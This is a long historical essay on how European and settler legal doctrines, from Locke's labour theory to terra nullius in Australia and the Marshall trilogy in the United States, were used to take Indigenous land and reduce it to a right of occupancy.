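Vitoria's argument allowed conquest only in response to something the Indians did, such as closing a port or attacking a missionary. English colonists more often wanted farmland than trade, and a ruler could welcome merchants and still keep his fields and forests. The argument that property depends on use served the colonists better, because under it people who had wronged nobody could lose land they had not farmed.

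Gentili agreed that nobody could take occupied land, but he described almost all of the New World under Spanish rule as unoccupied. He also held that idle land belonged to whoever would take it, even if it lay in another ruler's territory, because of "that law of nature which abhors a vacuum". As a precedent, he cited the Roman emperor Pertinax's offer of uncultivated land to anyone willing to improve it. John Winthrop, the first governor of Massachusetts, argued in 1629 that the Indians there enclosed no land and kept no cattle to improve it, so they had a right only to what they used and the English could have the rest.

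The philosopher John Locke built the idea into a theory of property in his *Second Treatise of Government*, published in late 1689. Locke argued that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but that each person owns his own labour. By working on something he joins his labour to it and makes it his, provided that he leaves enough for others and lets nothing spoil. An Indian who kills a deer therefore owns it, but he does not own the forest, because he has not worked the soil. If a holder leaves land uncultivated or lets its produce rot, the land counts as waste and "might be the possession of any other".

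Locke thought everyone gained when land was enclosed and farmed. He compared an English acre yielding wheat worth £5 a year with an equally fertile acre in America, and put an Indian's profit from the American acre at less than a thousandth of that. An Indian king with a large territory, he wrote, was worse fed, housed and clothed than an English day labourer. He reasoned that since a farmer needs much less land than a hunter, enclosing some land in effect gave land back to mankind.

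But Locke did not apply the rule to common land in England. Villagers there held it under an agreement backed by law, so an outsider could not fence off a piece merely because nobody had ploughed it. Locke saw no comparable agreement in America and treated common land there as still open to all. Vitoria had listed the Indians' laws, magistrates and system of exchange as evidence that they were owners. If they had such institutions, they could presumably have agreed to hold a forest in common, as English villagers held a heath. Locke needed to answer this objection but did not.

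Lind cautions that Locke was defending individuals' property, not European sovereigns' territorial claims. But Locke knew the colonies from his work as secretary to the proprietors of Carolina. He had also worked on Carolina's constitution, under which the natives' idolatry and ignorance gave the colonists no right to expel them. Locke agreed with Vitoria that people could not lose their land for unbelief, but he differed on what made land property.

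Vattel turned an argument like Locke's into a rule for states. He thought a state could occupy untilled land and confine the Indians within narrower limits. Yet he condemned the conquest of Mexico and Peru, whose peoples farmed, and praised the New England Puritans for buying land from the Indians.

Roger Williams, a minister who lived among the Narragansett and later founded Rhode Island, objected in the 1630s that the Indians did use their forests. They burned the undergrowth once or twice a year to improve the hunting. English noblemen also kept large parks for deer, and no settler claimed the right to move into one.

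## Was Australia taken under a doctrine of terra nullius?

British officials in Australia seldom argued that unfarmed land was free to take, though the argument would have suited them because most people there lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. They also did not use the phrase terra nullius, which became common in legal writing only in the early twentieth century. They granted the land to settlers as if nobody owned it, and lawyers worked out the legal justification later, mostly in disputes between colonists.

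### Cook's instructions

The National Library of Australia's *James Cook's secret instructions* reprints the orders the Admiralty gave Cook in July 1768 to search for a great southern continent. He was to take possession of "Convenient Situations" there "with the Consent of the Natives" or, if he found the country uninhabited, to put up marks as its first discoverer. Lord Morton, president of the Royal Society, which sponsored the voyage, also advised Cook. According to the extract in the National Library's *Hints offered to the consideration of Captain Cook*, Morton considered the inhabitants of any land Cook reached to be its "legal possessors". He thought that no European nation could settle among them without their consent, and that conquest could give no just title over people who "could never be the Aggressors".

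Cook found no such continent. On 22 August 1770, from an island off Cape York, he claimed the east coast of Australia for George III without the consent of the people who lived there. Brett (2024), in a submission to Victoria's Yoorrook Justice Commission, an inquiry into colonisation, concludes that Cook assumed a doctrine of discovery and breached his instructions. In Cook's defence, the consent clause applied to the continent he had not found, and a separate order to take possession of undiscovered islands did not mention consent. But the Admiralty is very unlikely to have wanted him to seek consent from the people of that continent and not from the people of other lands he reached.

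Joseph Banks, the naturalist on Cook's voyage, told a House of Commons committee in 1785 that Britain could not expect to buy land in Australia, because the inhabitants wanted nothing it could offer except food. The government sent the First Fleet in 1787 without planning a treaty. It instructed the early governors to protect Aboriginal people and "the enjoyment of their possessions", as quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Australian Law as Applied to Aborigines*. It also authorised them to grant land to settlers, but did not explain how they could do both.

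### What it meant to be "settled"

In *Of the Countries Subject to the Laws of England*, a section of his *Commentaries*, Blackstone limited settled colonies to land that English subjects had found "desert and uncultivated". Land already cultivated could become British only by conquest or treaty. He had no category for a country whose inhabitants did not farm.

Nobody needed to classify New South Wales as conquered, ceded or settled until 1819, when a judge, Barron Field, disputed Governor Lachlan Macquarie's power to tax the colonists. The Aboriginal inhabitants had no part in the dispute. The government's law officers in London advised that Britain had taken possession of the colony as "desert and uninhabited", not by conquest or treaty. This helped the colonists, because the king could make law by himself in a conquered country but could not tax English settlers in an empty one without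 Parliament's approval.

The classification still mattered a great deal to Aboriginal people, because it meant that lawyers saw no earlier land law to preserve. English law arrived with the First Fleet as "invisible baggage", in the words of the educational website Mabo Native Title, and applied as far as it suited local conditions. Colonial courts recognised only titles that came from the Crown, which Aboriginal people did not have.

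The government dealt with Aboriginal people as individuals rather than as communities, as the Australian Law Reform Commission notes, and so had nobody to negotiate with for land. As British subjects, they could in theory own property and sue, but courts refused to hear their evidence on the ground that they did not understand the oath.

### Batman's treaty

The government had to state its position on land in 1835, when the colonist John Batman claimed to have bought some from the Kulin peoples. Batman represented the Port Phillip Association, a group of investors from Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania). On 6 June he met Kulin headmen near what became Melbourne. By his account, they granted him 600,000 acres in return for blankets, axes, flour and other goods, and a yearly tribute.

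In eMelbourne's *Batman's Treaties*, the historian Bain Attwood thinks the Kulin probably understood the meeting differently from Batman. Batman performed an old English ceremony in which the seller hands over a piece of soil to represent all the land being sold. In a Kulin ceremony called Tanderrum, hosts gave strangers foliage to show that the strangers could use the land and be protected on it, but did not own it. In return, the strangers had to share what they had. Attwood adds that the Kulin met their obligations but Batman and the other colonists did not.

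Sir Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, rejected the purchase. *Governor Bourke's Proclamation 1835 (UK)* declared such agreements "void and of no effect against the rights of the Crown" and treated anyone who occupied land under them as a trespasser on "vacant Lands of the Crown".

Officials justified this by the Crown's exclusive right of pre-emption. But an exclusive right to buy land implies that someone else owns it, which is inconsistent with treating the land as vacant. Elsewhere the Crown used pre-emption to buy land from its indigenous owners, while in New South Wales it granted the land to settlers without buying it. Attwood suggests that officials avoided the question of Aboriginal ownership because approving Batman's treaties would have meant admitting that British settlement since 1788 was illegal. Founding Docs' *Governor Bourke's Proclamation 1835 (UK)* notes that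 many people at the time thought Aboriginal people had rights in the land, and that a House of Commons report confirmed this in 1837. Even so, the law nearly always followed Bourke's proclamation.

### Two murder trials and a park

Judges in Sydney did not at first accept that English law was the only law in the colony. In 1829 the Supreme Court held that it could not try an Aboriginal man, Ballard, for killing another Aboriginal man near the centre of the town. Kercher (1998), in *Recognition of Indigenous Legal Autonomy in Nineteenth Century New South Wales*, recovered the judgment from one of the judges' notebooks. Chief Justice Francis Forbes said he knew of no principle that made people in "a newly found country" subject to their finders' laws in quarrels among themselves. Justice James Dowling added that an Englishman had no right "wantonly to deprive" an Aboriginal man of his property.

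Seven years later the Crown charged Jack Congo Murrell with a similar killing. His barrister argued that New South Wales fitted none of Blackstone's categories, because it had been full of people, Britain had never been at war with them, and they had not ceded it. He thought that, strictly, the newcomers ought to obey the local law. He also argued that English law could not bind people it did not protect, since they could neither testify nor recover "those lands which have been torn from them".

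Justice William Burton rejected the argument. He thought the tribes had no common authority and that their practices were little more than revenge. Forbes and Dowling agreed, reversing their 1829 position. Towards Truth's *Rex v Jack Congo Murrell (1836) 1 Legge 72* records that Murrell was found not guilty on the facts, but the ruling on jurisdiction stood.

Neither trial decided who owned the land. The leading authority on that question came from a dispute about a public park. In 1823 the governor granted William Hutchinson 1,400 acres near Sydney, reserving the right to take back up to ten acres for public purposes. The colonial government used that right in 1882 to take land for the park. William Cooper, who by then owned the land, argued that the reservation broke the English rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a grant can leave future ownership uncertain. The judges therefore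 had to decide how much English law had applied in New South Wales in 1823.

In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), a Privy Council case, Lord Watson described the colony at annexation as "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law", and added that it had no land law or tenure. English law therefore applied, but he held that the rule against perpetuities did not suit Crown grants in a young colony, and Cooper lost his ten acres. Neither Cooper nor the government had any reason to dispute what Watson wrote about the original inhabitants, and no Aboriginal person was a party to the case.

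Blackstone had written of an "uninhabited" country, and Watson's word "practically" extended that description to a country with inhabitants. Simpson, in *Mabo, International Law, Terra Nullius and the Stories of Settlement* (1993), argues that the word made them "physically present but legally irrelevant". Later courts nevertheless treated Watson's judgment as authoritative, as two of the *Mabo* judges observed in a passage that *Mabo Native Title* discusses.

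### The Yolngu go to court

In December 1968, Yolngu clans from the Gove Peninsula in the Northern Territory brought the first Aboriginal native title claim before an Australian court. The government had opened part of their reserve to bauxite mining in 1963 without consulting them, and they had sent Parliament a petition on bark. The government then leased the land to the company Nabalco for 42 years.

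In *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), Justice Richard Blackburn heard Yolngu witnesses describe their own law. He found "a subtle and elaborate system" that could be called "a government of laws, and not of men" as much as any other, which contradicted Watson's description of a country without settled law. But Blackburn held that whether a colony was settled or conquered was "a matter of law", and that *Cooper v Stuart* bound him on the point. He therefore ruled that Yolngu country had been acquired as if it had no legal system, even though he accepted that it had one.

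He also thought the clans' relationship to their land was not property, because he took property to generally include the power to exclude others and to sell. He was not satisfied that each clan's ancestors had been linked to the same areas in 1788. The Yolngu had to prove who held which land 183 years earlier, without the Crown having to prove that the country had ever been empty.

Blackburn later advised the government and opposition in a confidential memorandum that Aboriginal land rights were "morally right and socially expedient". Parliament legislated for them in the Northern Territory in 1976, and the High Court overruled his decision on native title in *Mabo*.

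### From res nullius to terra nullius

Blackburn decided the case without considering terra nullius. The phrase has a separate history, which Andrew Fitzmaurice has traced.

Roman lawyers used the term res nullius for things that belonged to nobody, such as wild animals. Whoever first took such a thing became its owner. Vitoria and Soto used the idea against Spain's claim by discovery, and Fitzmaurice finds that later writers also used it mostly to argue against taking land. Gentili used the same reasoning to support taking land, but he had to claim that the land was not in use, and he described the New World as almost wholly unoccupied.

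In 1888 the German jurist Ferdinand von Martitz proposed a different test while drafting rules on occupation for the Institut de Droit International, an association of leading international lawyers. Under his definition, a region would be territorium nullius, inhabited or not, if it was outside the sovereignty or protectorate of a state belonging to the community of international law. Édouard Engelhardt, a French diplomat, objected that this ignored the sovereignty of the peoples who lived in such regions. The Institut left the definition out of the declaration it adopted.

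Martitz's test was much harder for a people outside Europe to pass. To show that land was not res nullius, its inhabitants needed only to show that they owned it, and even Locke would have accepted a ploughed field as proof. Under Martitz's test, a country with ploughed fields, a king, courts, taxes and an army was still territorium nullius unless European states had already admitted it to their community. Those states decided whom to admit, and they stood to gain territory by refusing.

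In principle this test concerned only sovereignty, so a new government could still respect the inhabitants' property. However, the settled-colony rule gave British courts little reason to respect it.

The phrase terra nullius appeared occasionally in the late nineteenth century, including in an arbitration between Britain and Venezuela in 1899. In 1909 the jurist Camille Piccioni applied it to Spitsbergen, an Arctic island where people from several European countries lived but no state governed. Spitsbergen had no indigenous population to dispossess. In 1940 the historian Ernest Scott applied the phrase to Britain's acquisition of Australia. Justice Lionel Murphy introduced it to the High Court in 1979, taking it from the International Court of Justice's opinion on Western Sahara.

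### Does it matter that nobody used the phrase?

Henry Reynolds made terra nullius famous in Australia with *The Law of the Land* (1987). He argued that Britain had treated the continent as ownerless although the law of the time did not justify it, and that British lawyers had confused sovereignty with property. He also showed that officials in London in the 1830s and 1840s accepted that Aboriginal people had rights in land and tried to protect their access to it.

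David Ritter argued in 1996 that Australian courts had never relied on a doctrine of terra nullius. Colonists did not need one, he wrote, because they assumed that Aboriginal people were too primitive to own land. In his view, rejecting the doctrine anyway let the judges in *Mabo* present their decision as a break with the past.

Michael Connor went further in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005), accusing Reynolds and other historians of making the doctrine up. He argued that the term had only ever meant land without a sovereign, and so could not explain why anyone lost property. Attwood agrees that historians have read the term back into the past, but he thinks that whether Britain recognised native title depended mainly on politics and local circumstances, and that officials chose their legal arguments to suit those conditions.

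Connor is right about the phrase, but that changes little about what happened. Governors gave away land without buying it, Bourke called inhabited country vacant, and the Privy Council found that the country had no land law. These acts had the effect that Reynolds attributed to terra nullius.

The dispute matters both for explaining the dispossession and for remedying it. If Ritter and Attwood are right, the doctrine did not cause the dispossession, and a court that repudiates the doctrine corrects an explanation that lawyers supplied afterwards. Simpson thinks it would be honest to admit that Britain conquered Australia, and the history of Van Diemen's Land supports him.

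### War against British subjects in Van Diemen's Land

Britain occupied Tasmania in 1803 and made no treaty with its people, who probably numbered several thousand. In the 1820s the government granted much of their best hunting country to sheep farmers. The war that followed killed more than two hundred colonists and a larger number of Aboriginal people.

Officials could not decide whether the Aboriginal people they were fighting were subjects or foreigners. In 1825 the Colonial Secretary, Lord Bathurst, told the governor to repel Aboriginal attacks as if they came from the subjects of a recognised state. On 1 November 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur instead proclaimed martial law against Aboriginal people in the settled districts and kept it in force for more than three years.

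Martial law suspends the ordinary protection of the courts within a government's own territory. Soldiers could now shoot Aboriginal people in those districts without facing a murder charge, although Arthur told them to use force only as a last resort. A war against a foreign people would have been a conquest, and under Blackstone's rule their laws would have remained in force. Because the Aboriginal people of Van Diemen's Land were formally British subjects, the army could fight them and lawyers could still call the colony settled.

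In February 1830 Arthur offered £5 for each Aboriginal adult captured alive and £2 for each child. That September the colony's solicitor-general, Alfred Stephen, later chief justice of New South Wales, told a public meeting in Hobart that the government had to protect the convicts it sent to work on remote farms, even if this meant exterminating the Aboriginal people. Kercher notes that the authorities sent Ballard, whom the Sydney judges had declined to try, to help hunt the island's Aboriginal people.

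In October 1830 Arthur ordered about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to advance across the settled districts in what became known as the Black Line. He hoped to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula in the south-east. In about seven weeks the men captured two people and killed two.

George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as a negotiator, had more success. Between 1830 and 1834 he persuaded most of the survivors to leave their country, sometimes with armed men nearby, and the government moved about two hundred people to Flinders Island in Bass Strait. Most of them died there, many from respiratory disease. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur, and that they had kept their side of it. They were describing a cession, although the government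 had never put one in writing. In 1847 the government moved the last 47 exiles to Oyster Cove, near Hobart. By then Arthur had admitted that it was a serious mistake not to make a treaty at the start.

When Truganini, one of the exiles, died in 1876, colonists wrongly declared the Aboriginal Tasmanians extinct. Families descended from Aboriginal women and European sealers were living on the Bass Strait islands, and others had survived on the main island. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Under a 1995 state law, Tasmania has returned several areas of land to the Aboriginal community, including Wybalenna, the settlement on Flinders Island where many of the exiles are buried.

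## How did the US Supreme Court reduce Native ownership to a right of occupancy?

Unlike the Crown in Australia, which gave land to settlers without buying it, the United States usually paid the people who lived on the land. According to the legal scholar Eric Kades in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), it spent more than $800 million on Native land and seldom relied on conquest alone. By buying the land, the government acknowledged that Native people owned something. The Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Marshall defined what they owned in three cases between 1823 and 1832, known as the Marshall trilogy.

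### A lawsuit that both sides wanted

In June 1773 William Murray, the agent of a group of Philadelphia merchants, arrived at the British fort at Kaskaskia on the Mississippi. British officials warned him that private subjects could not buy land from Indians, but on 5 July he bought two large tracts from the Kaskaskia, Peoria and Cahokia. They were what remained of the Illinois peoples, whose population fell from about 10,500 in 1680 to about 500 in 1800. Murray then formed a second company and brought in Lord Dunmore, the governor of Virginia, who recommended the first purchase to the British government. In October 1775 the second company bought two tracts along the Wabash River from the Piankashaw.

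The two companies merged during the American Revolution and spent more than thirty years asking Virginia and then Congress to confirm their deeds. They offered the United States up to three quarters of the land and pointed out that the government would then avoid paying the Indians a second time. Congress refused, and between 1803 and 1809 federal negotiators bought most of the land from the tribes again. The government then began selling it to settlers.

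Thomas Johnson, an investor in the Wabash purchase and a former Supreme Court justice, died in 1819. His son and grandson inherited his claim and sued William McIntosh, who had obtained nearly 12,000 acres in Illinois from the federal government. Kades mapped the two sets of claims and found that they did not overlap. McIntosh disputed none of the facts, and after winning in the lower court he consented to an appeal. Kades concludes that the parties arranged the suit to get a ruling on whether private purchases from Indians were valid. The law professor Matthew Fletcher, in *Bizindan Miinawa (Listen Again)*, calls the case fake and notes that no tribal nation took part.

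The parties agreed that the chiefs had authority to sell and that their tribes rightfully possessed the land. But Kades cites evidence that the Piankashaw sellers lacked the support of other Piankashaw, and that the neighbouring Wea may have had a claim to part of the land. As in *Cooper v Stuart*, neither party had any reason to raise either issue.

### A lease without a landlord

In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823), Marshall began with the rule that discovery gave a European government title against its rivals. He concluded that the inhabitants remained "the rightful occupants of the soil", with a legal right to keep and use it, but that discovery had ended their power to sell it to anyone they chose. The Crown, and later the United States, held the ultimate title and could grant the land while Native people still lived there. The new owner could take possession only after the government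 had extinguished the right of occupancy by purchase or conquest.

Marshall compared this right to a lease for a term of years, which keeps the landlord out without denying that he owns the land. The comparison is awkward because a tenant gets a lease from the owner, but the Illinois and Piankashaw were already living on the land when others claimed to own it.

Marshall's main evidence was the long series of charters in which English kings had granted almost the whole Atlantic coast while Indians occupied it. Nearly every land title in the colonies there went back to such a grant. If the Indians had been full owners, the kings would have granted land that was not theirs.

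Marshall called it an "extravagant" pretension to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest. But he reasoned that once a country had been acquired and held under such a rule, and most of its people's property depended on it, the rule became law and no court could question it. "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, McIntosh's side had argued from Locke's labour theory of property. Marshall declined to decide whether farmers had a right to expel hunters, although he found some excuse for the Europeans in the "character and habits" of the Native people, whom he described as fierce savages.

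Marshall could have decided the case without any of this. A royal proclamation of 1763, which he held valid, had forbidden private purchases in the region. He also gave a second reason, which Kades thinks explains the result. Someone who bought land from a tribe held it under that tribe's law, and the tribe could cancel the sale. On this reasoning, the purchasers lost under the tribes' own laws, because the Illinois and Piankashaw had in effect canceled the earlier sales by selling the same land to the United States.

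*Property and Empire* attributes the opinion's apparent incoherence to an imperial legal tradition that applied one body of law among "civilized" nations and another to everyone else. This explanation fits Marshall's statement that the ordinary law of conquest, under which the conquered kept their property, could not apply to Indians. It also fits his very different treatment of Juan Percheman's Spanish grant ten years later.

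### One lawful buyer

Pre-emption also affected the price of land, an effect Marshall did not discuss. Kades imagines two speculators and two tracts that the Indians would sell for two cents an acre. The speculators can resell the land for $3 an acre. If they agree to bid low and take one tract each, they make $2.98 an acre. But such an agreement is hard to keep because each is tempted to outbid the other and take both tracts, so they end up paying a dollar an acre. A law that makes the government the only buyer keeps the price low, as the agreement would, because nobody else can bid.

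In 1820 Congress set a minimum price of $1.25 an acre for public land, which gives an idea of how much money was at stake. Suppose that keeping a million acres is worth two cents an acre to a tribe, and that surveying and selling the land costs 25 cents an acre, so a buyer can pay up to $1 an acre without making a loss. Competing buyers would push the price towards $1, and the tribe would receive nearly $1 million. If the government is the only buyer, the tribe can only accept its offer or keep the land, and may have to settle for little more than $20,000. The difference, about $980,000, goes to the government, or to settlers if the government sells cheaply.

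Real speculators would have bid less than this, because they would have had to wait for settlers to arrive. A buyer who expected to wait twenty years and wanted a 6 per cent annual return would pay about 31 cents, still fifteen times the tribe's minimum, for land that would eventually bring him $1.

The actual price gap was at least as large. Kades finds that east of the Mississippi the government generally bought land from the tribes for less than two cents an acre and sold it to settlers for $2 an acre, the minimum price before 1820. Expenses accounted for little of the difference. Surveys, salaries and land commissions in Indiana cost about $90,000 up to the War of 1812, roughly what the Vincennes land office collected in its first five months.

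Pre-emption alone cannot explain these prices. The government was the only buyer, but a tribe with an undisputed claim was also the only seller, and if it was in a position to refuse, it might have held out for a good share of the $1. Marshall's rule formally allowed it to refuse, so Kades looks at what weakened the tribes' bargaining position. In 1786 American negotiators implied that they would attack the Shawnee, although the secretary of war later admitted that the country could not have fought an Indian war with any prospect of success. Other officials exploited rivalries between tribes. In 1803 William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, bought 8.9 million acres, including all of southern Illinois, mainly from a Kaskaskia band that the government had counted at thirty people in 1796. Neighbouring tribes disputed the band's right to sell so much, and Harrison paid partly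 by promising to protect it from them.

Settlement on purchased land also lowered the price of neighboring land. Settlers brought smallpox, cleared the forest and killed the game, so hunting grounds became worth less to the Native people who depended on them. The government could then buy those grounds cheaply and repeat the process.

Officials usually gave other reasons for banning private purchases. New York's constitution of 1777 referred to frauds against the Indians that had caused dangerous discontent, and a war provoked by a speculator would harm settlers who had nothing to do with him. These concerns were real, but Kades points out that the government could have addressed them by running a public auction and passing the proceeds to the tribe. His argument is more convincing about the rule's effect than about Marshall's motives, although Marshall did observe in *Johnson* that the states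 had ceded their western lands to the Union as "a productive fund".

Native leaders understood the effect. In August 1793 a group of tribes told American commissioners that they had never agreed to give the king, or any other nation, the exclusive right to buy their land. If the king had promised the United States that it alone among white people could buy the land, they said, that was "an affair which concerns you and him, and not us".

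### Jefferson's purchases and Jackson's removal

President Thomas Jefferson saw Indian land mainly as something to buy. In 1808 he told visiting tribes that they were "always free to say 'no'". But in an 1803 letter to Harrison he had explained how to make refusal less likely. The government would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at its trading houses, because they would then sell land to pay. Jefferson expected the Indians to become farmers, who would need less land, and to live among the settlers or move west. He also wrote that if a tribe went to war, the government should seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi.

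In 1802, under Jefferson, the federal government promised Georgia that it would buy out the Indian title to land within the state when it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The Cherokee ceded land several times and then refused to cede any more. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, printed partly in their own script. Cultivating their land made them less willing to leave it, and it also meant that they did not fit Vattel's argument that Europeans could take land from people who did not cultivate it.

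Beginning in December 1828, Georgia passed laws that divided the Cherokee country among its counties and abolished the Cherokee government. Prospectors then found gold there. Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, told the Cherokee that he could not protect them from a state's laws. In his first annual message to Congress, he dismissed claims to land that Indians had merely "seen from the mountain or passed in the chase", although the Cherokee farmed their land.

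The Indian Removal Act of May 1830 authorised the president to offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east. It did not authorise him to expel anyone, but Cherokee who declined the exchange would have to live under Georgia's laws, which barred them from testifying in court against a white person. Jefferson's officials had tried to make selling more attractive than refusing, and usually left the tribe part of its country. Jackson wanted all of the tribes' eastern land, and he let Georgia make life intolerable for the Cherokee who stayed.

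### Why the Cherokee could not sue

The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws. They sued there directly because the Constitution lets the Court hear suits between a state and a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall wrote that a case "better calculated to excite" the judges' sympathies could scarcely be imagined, but he dismissed the suit.

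In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a political society capable of governing themselves. But they lived within the boundaries of the United States and under its protection, so he did not consider them a foreign state under the Constitution. He called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship with the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian". The Court therefore had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether Georgia's laws were valid.

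Marshall was also unclear about the land. He wrote that the Indians had an "unquestionable" right to the land they occupied until they voluntarily ceded it, but also that the United States asserted a title to it "independent of their will". The two statements are compatible only if the United States was claiming a right to possess the land after the Indians' right ended.

In *The case of the Cherokee Nation against the State of Georgia*, Justice Smith Thompson complained that the majority had not considered the merits. He thought the Cherokee were a foreign state and the Court should grant the injunction, and Justice Joseph Story agreed. The *Cherokee Phoenix* printed Thompson's dissent in July 1831. Under the majority's ruling, the Cherokee could sign treaties with the United States but could not sue a state in the Supreme Court for violating them.

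### Worcester against Johnson

The same questions returned the following year in a case the Court could hear, because a 1789 law let it review state court judgments that rejected rights claimed under federal treaties and laws. In December 1830 Georgia had made it a crime for white people to live in the Cherokee Nation without a state licence and an oath to support Georgia's constitution and laws. The act, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case, also provided for an armed guard to protect the gold mines. Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived in the Nation with Cherokee and federal permission, refused to comply. Georgia convicted him and another missionary, Elizur Butler, and sentenced both to four years' hard labour, according to DocsTeach's *Worcester v. Georgia*.

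On 3 March 1832 the Court held that Georgia's act was void because it conflicted with the Constitution, federal law and the treaties with the Cherokee. In his opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall gave discovery a much narrower meaning than he had nine years earlier. He wrote that the rule "shut out the right of competition among those who had agreed to it" but could not cancel the rights of people who had not, which was almost the same thing the tribes had told the commissioners in 1793.

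In *Johnson*, Marshall had held that the royal charters conveyed the land itself, subject only to the Indians' occupancy. In *Worcester* he called it an "extravagant and absurd idea" that settlers on the coast had acquired lawful power to occupy everything as far as the Pacific. He now held that a charter gave its holder only the right to buy what the inhabitants were willing to sell, and was "blank paper" as far as the Indians' rights were concerned. In *Johnson* he had written that Britain and the United States had established their claims "by the sword" as far west as the Mississippi, but in *Worcester* he wrote that the king had bought land from willing sellers and had never forced them to give it up.

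Marshall read the treaties in the same way. In the Treaty of Hopewell of 1785, the Cherokee had accepted American protection and allowed Congress to regulate their trade and manage "all their affairs". Marshall did not believe that they had meant to give up their government through a few words in an article about trade, though Georgia's supporters could read the phrase that way. He noted that the Cherokee chiefs had signed with marks and probably relied on an interpreter. "Protection does not imply the destruction of the protected," he wrote. The Treaty of Holston of 1791 had guaranteed Cherokee land, and it was still in force.

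In *Worcester*, Marshall did not overrule *Johnson*, and he kept its main practical consequence, that the United States was the only lawful buyer. Under *Johnson*, the government already owns the land before it buys and is waiting only for possession, while under *Worcester* it has only an exclusive right to make an offer. Even in *Worcester*, Marshall conceded that power and conquest "give rights" which the world accepts once the conqueror is in possession.

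Later judges cited *Worcester* mostly on self-government and usually followed *Johnson* on land. In 1835, however, the Court in *Mitchel v. United States* called the right of occupancy "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites". Singer's *Indian Title* contrasts this phrase with the Court's later, much less generous statements. Marshall died that year, and Jackson's appointees soon dominated the Court. In 1846 Marshall's successor, Roger Taney, wrote in *United States v. Rogers* that European governments had divided up the continent "as if it had been vacant and unoccupied land". Taney presented this as history, but as a description of the law it went beyond *Johnson*, in which Marshall had called the inhabitants rightful occupants.

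### The treaty that removed the Cherokee

Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester and Butler in prison. Jackson did nothing to help them. He had no direct order to carry out, because the Court's term had ended before it could respond to Georgia's defiance. Kades suggests that Jackson was in effect using Georgia as an agent of national policy. South Carolina was then threatening to nullify federal tariffs, and the administration did not want a confrontation with a second state. According to Teaching American History, Vice-president-elect Martin Van Buren organised a compromise under which Georgia repealed the law and the missionaries accepted a pardon. Georgia released them early in 1833. By then it had distributed Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery.

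Marshall had held that the Cherokee could lose their land only by consent, so the government still wanted a treaty. In December 1835, at New Echota, it signed one with a minority of Cherokee who believed that removal was inevitable, including Elias Boudinot, the *Phoenix*'s former editor. They gave up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi in exchange for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Neither the principal chief, John Ross, nor the Cherokee national council had authorised them to sign. Thousands of Cherokee signed a protest, but in May 1836 the Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority and would have failed if one senator had switched sides.

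The Cherokee had two years to leave, and most stayed. In May 1838 the army began to round them up at gunpoint and hold them in camps. About 16,000 people went west, many of them on foot through the following winter, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon after it. Opponents of the treaty killed Boudinot in 1839. On paper, the removal met the requirement of a voluntary cession. Harrison had used a similar method in Illinois in 1803, when he bought land from people whose neighbours disputed their right to sell it.

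### From occupancy to permission

*Johnson* left open whether the government had to pay if it took land that a tribe occupied. The Tee-Hit-Ton, a clan of the Tlingit people in Alaska, raised this question in the 1950s, after the federal government sold timber from the Tongass National Forest. The clan had between 60 and 70 members and claimed more than 350,000 acres. It sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it.

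The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the clan in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955). Justice Stanley Reed held that Congress had never specifically recognised the clan's ownership, and that the government could extinguish unrecognised occupancy without compensation. He described original Indian title as "permission from the whites to occupy" and wrote that it was "not a property right" (quoted in Singer). Congress could still choose to pay, but "as a matter of grace, not because of legal liability" (reprinted in Doctrine of Discovery's *Tee Hit Ton Indians v. United States (1955)*).

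Reed relied on *Johnson*, which he called a "great case". But Marshall had written that the government could end the right of occupancy by purchase or conquest, and it had neither bought the Tee-Hit-Ton's land nor fought them for it. The United States had bought Russia's claim to Alaska in 1867, but by Marshall's account such a purchase left the inhabitants' right of occupancy intact. Kades thinks *Tee-Hit-Ton* is inconsistent with *Johnson* and attributes the change to the country's growing power. He argues that the United States lost little by promising to pay for land while it was too weak to seize it cheaply, and no longer needed the promise once it was strong. He adds that it kept paying in nearly every case. In 1971 Congress extinguished aboriginal title throughout Alaska in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million.

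*City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005) concerned land bought in violation of the rule of pre-emption. New York had bought most of the Oneida's reservation without the federal approval that a 1790 law required. In the 1990s the Oneida bought back some parcels on the open market and refused to pay city taxes on them, arguing that they had recovered sovereignty over their own reservation. The Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cited the doctrine of discovery in a footnote as the source of the government's original title, but she based the decision mainly on the passage of two centuries and other people's reliance on New York's authority. Three months later a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to dismiss the Cayuga's claim for money, overturning a judgment of nearly $248 million. Courts had refused to recognise the titles of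 private speculators who broke the pre-emption rule, but they now held that the tribes had waited too long to challenge a state that had broken it. For much of that time, no federal court would have heard the tribes' claims.

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Johnson* or *Tee-Hit-Ton*. In November 2025 it declined to hear *Veneno v. United States*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wanted the Court to use the case to reconsider the related doctrine that Congress has plenary power over tribes.

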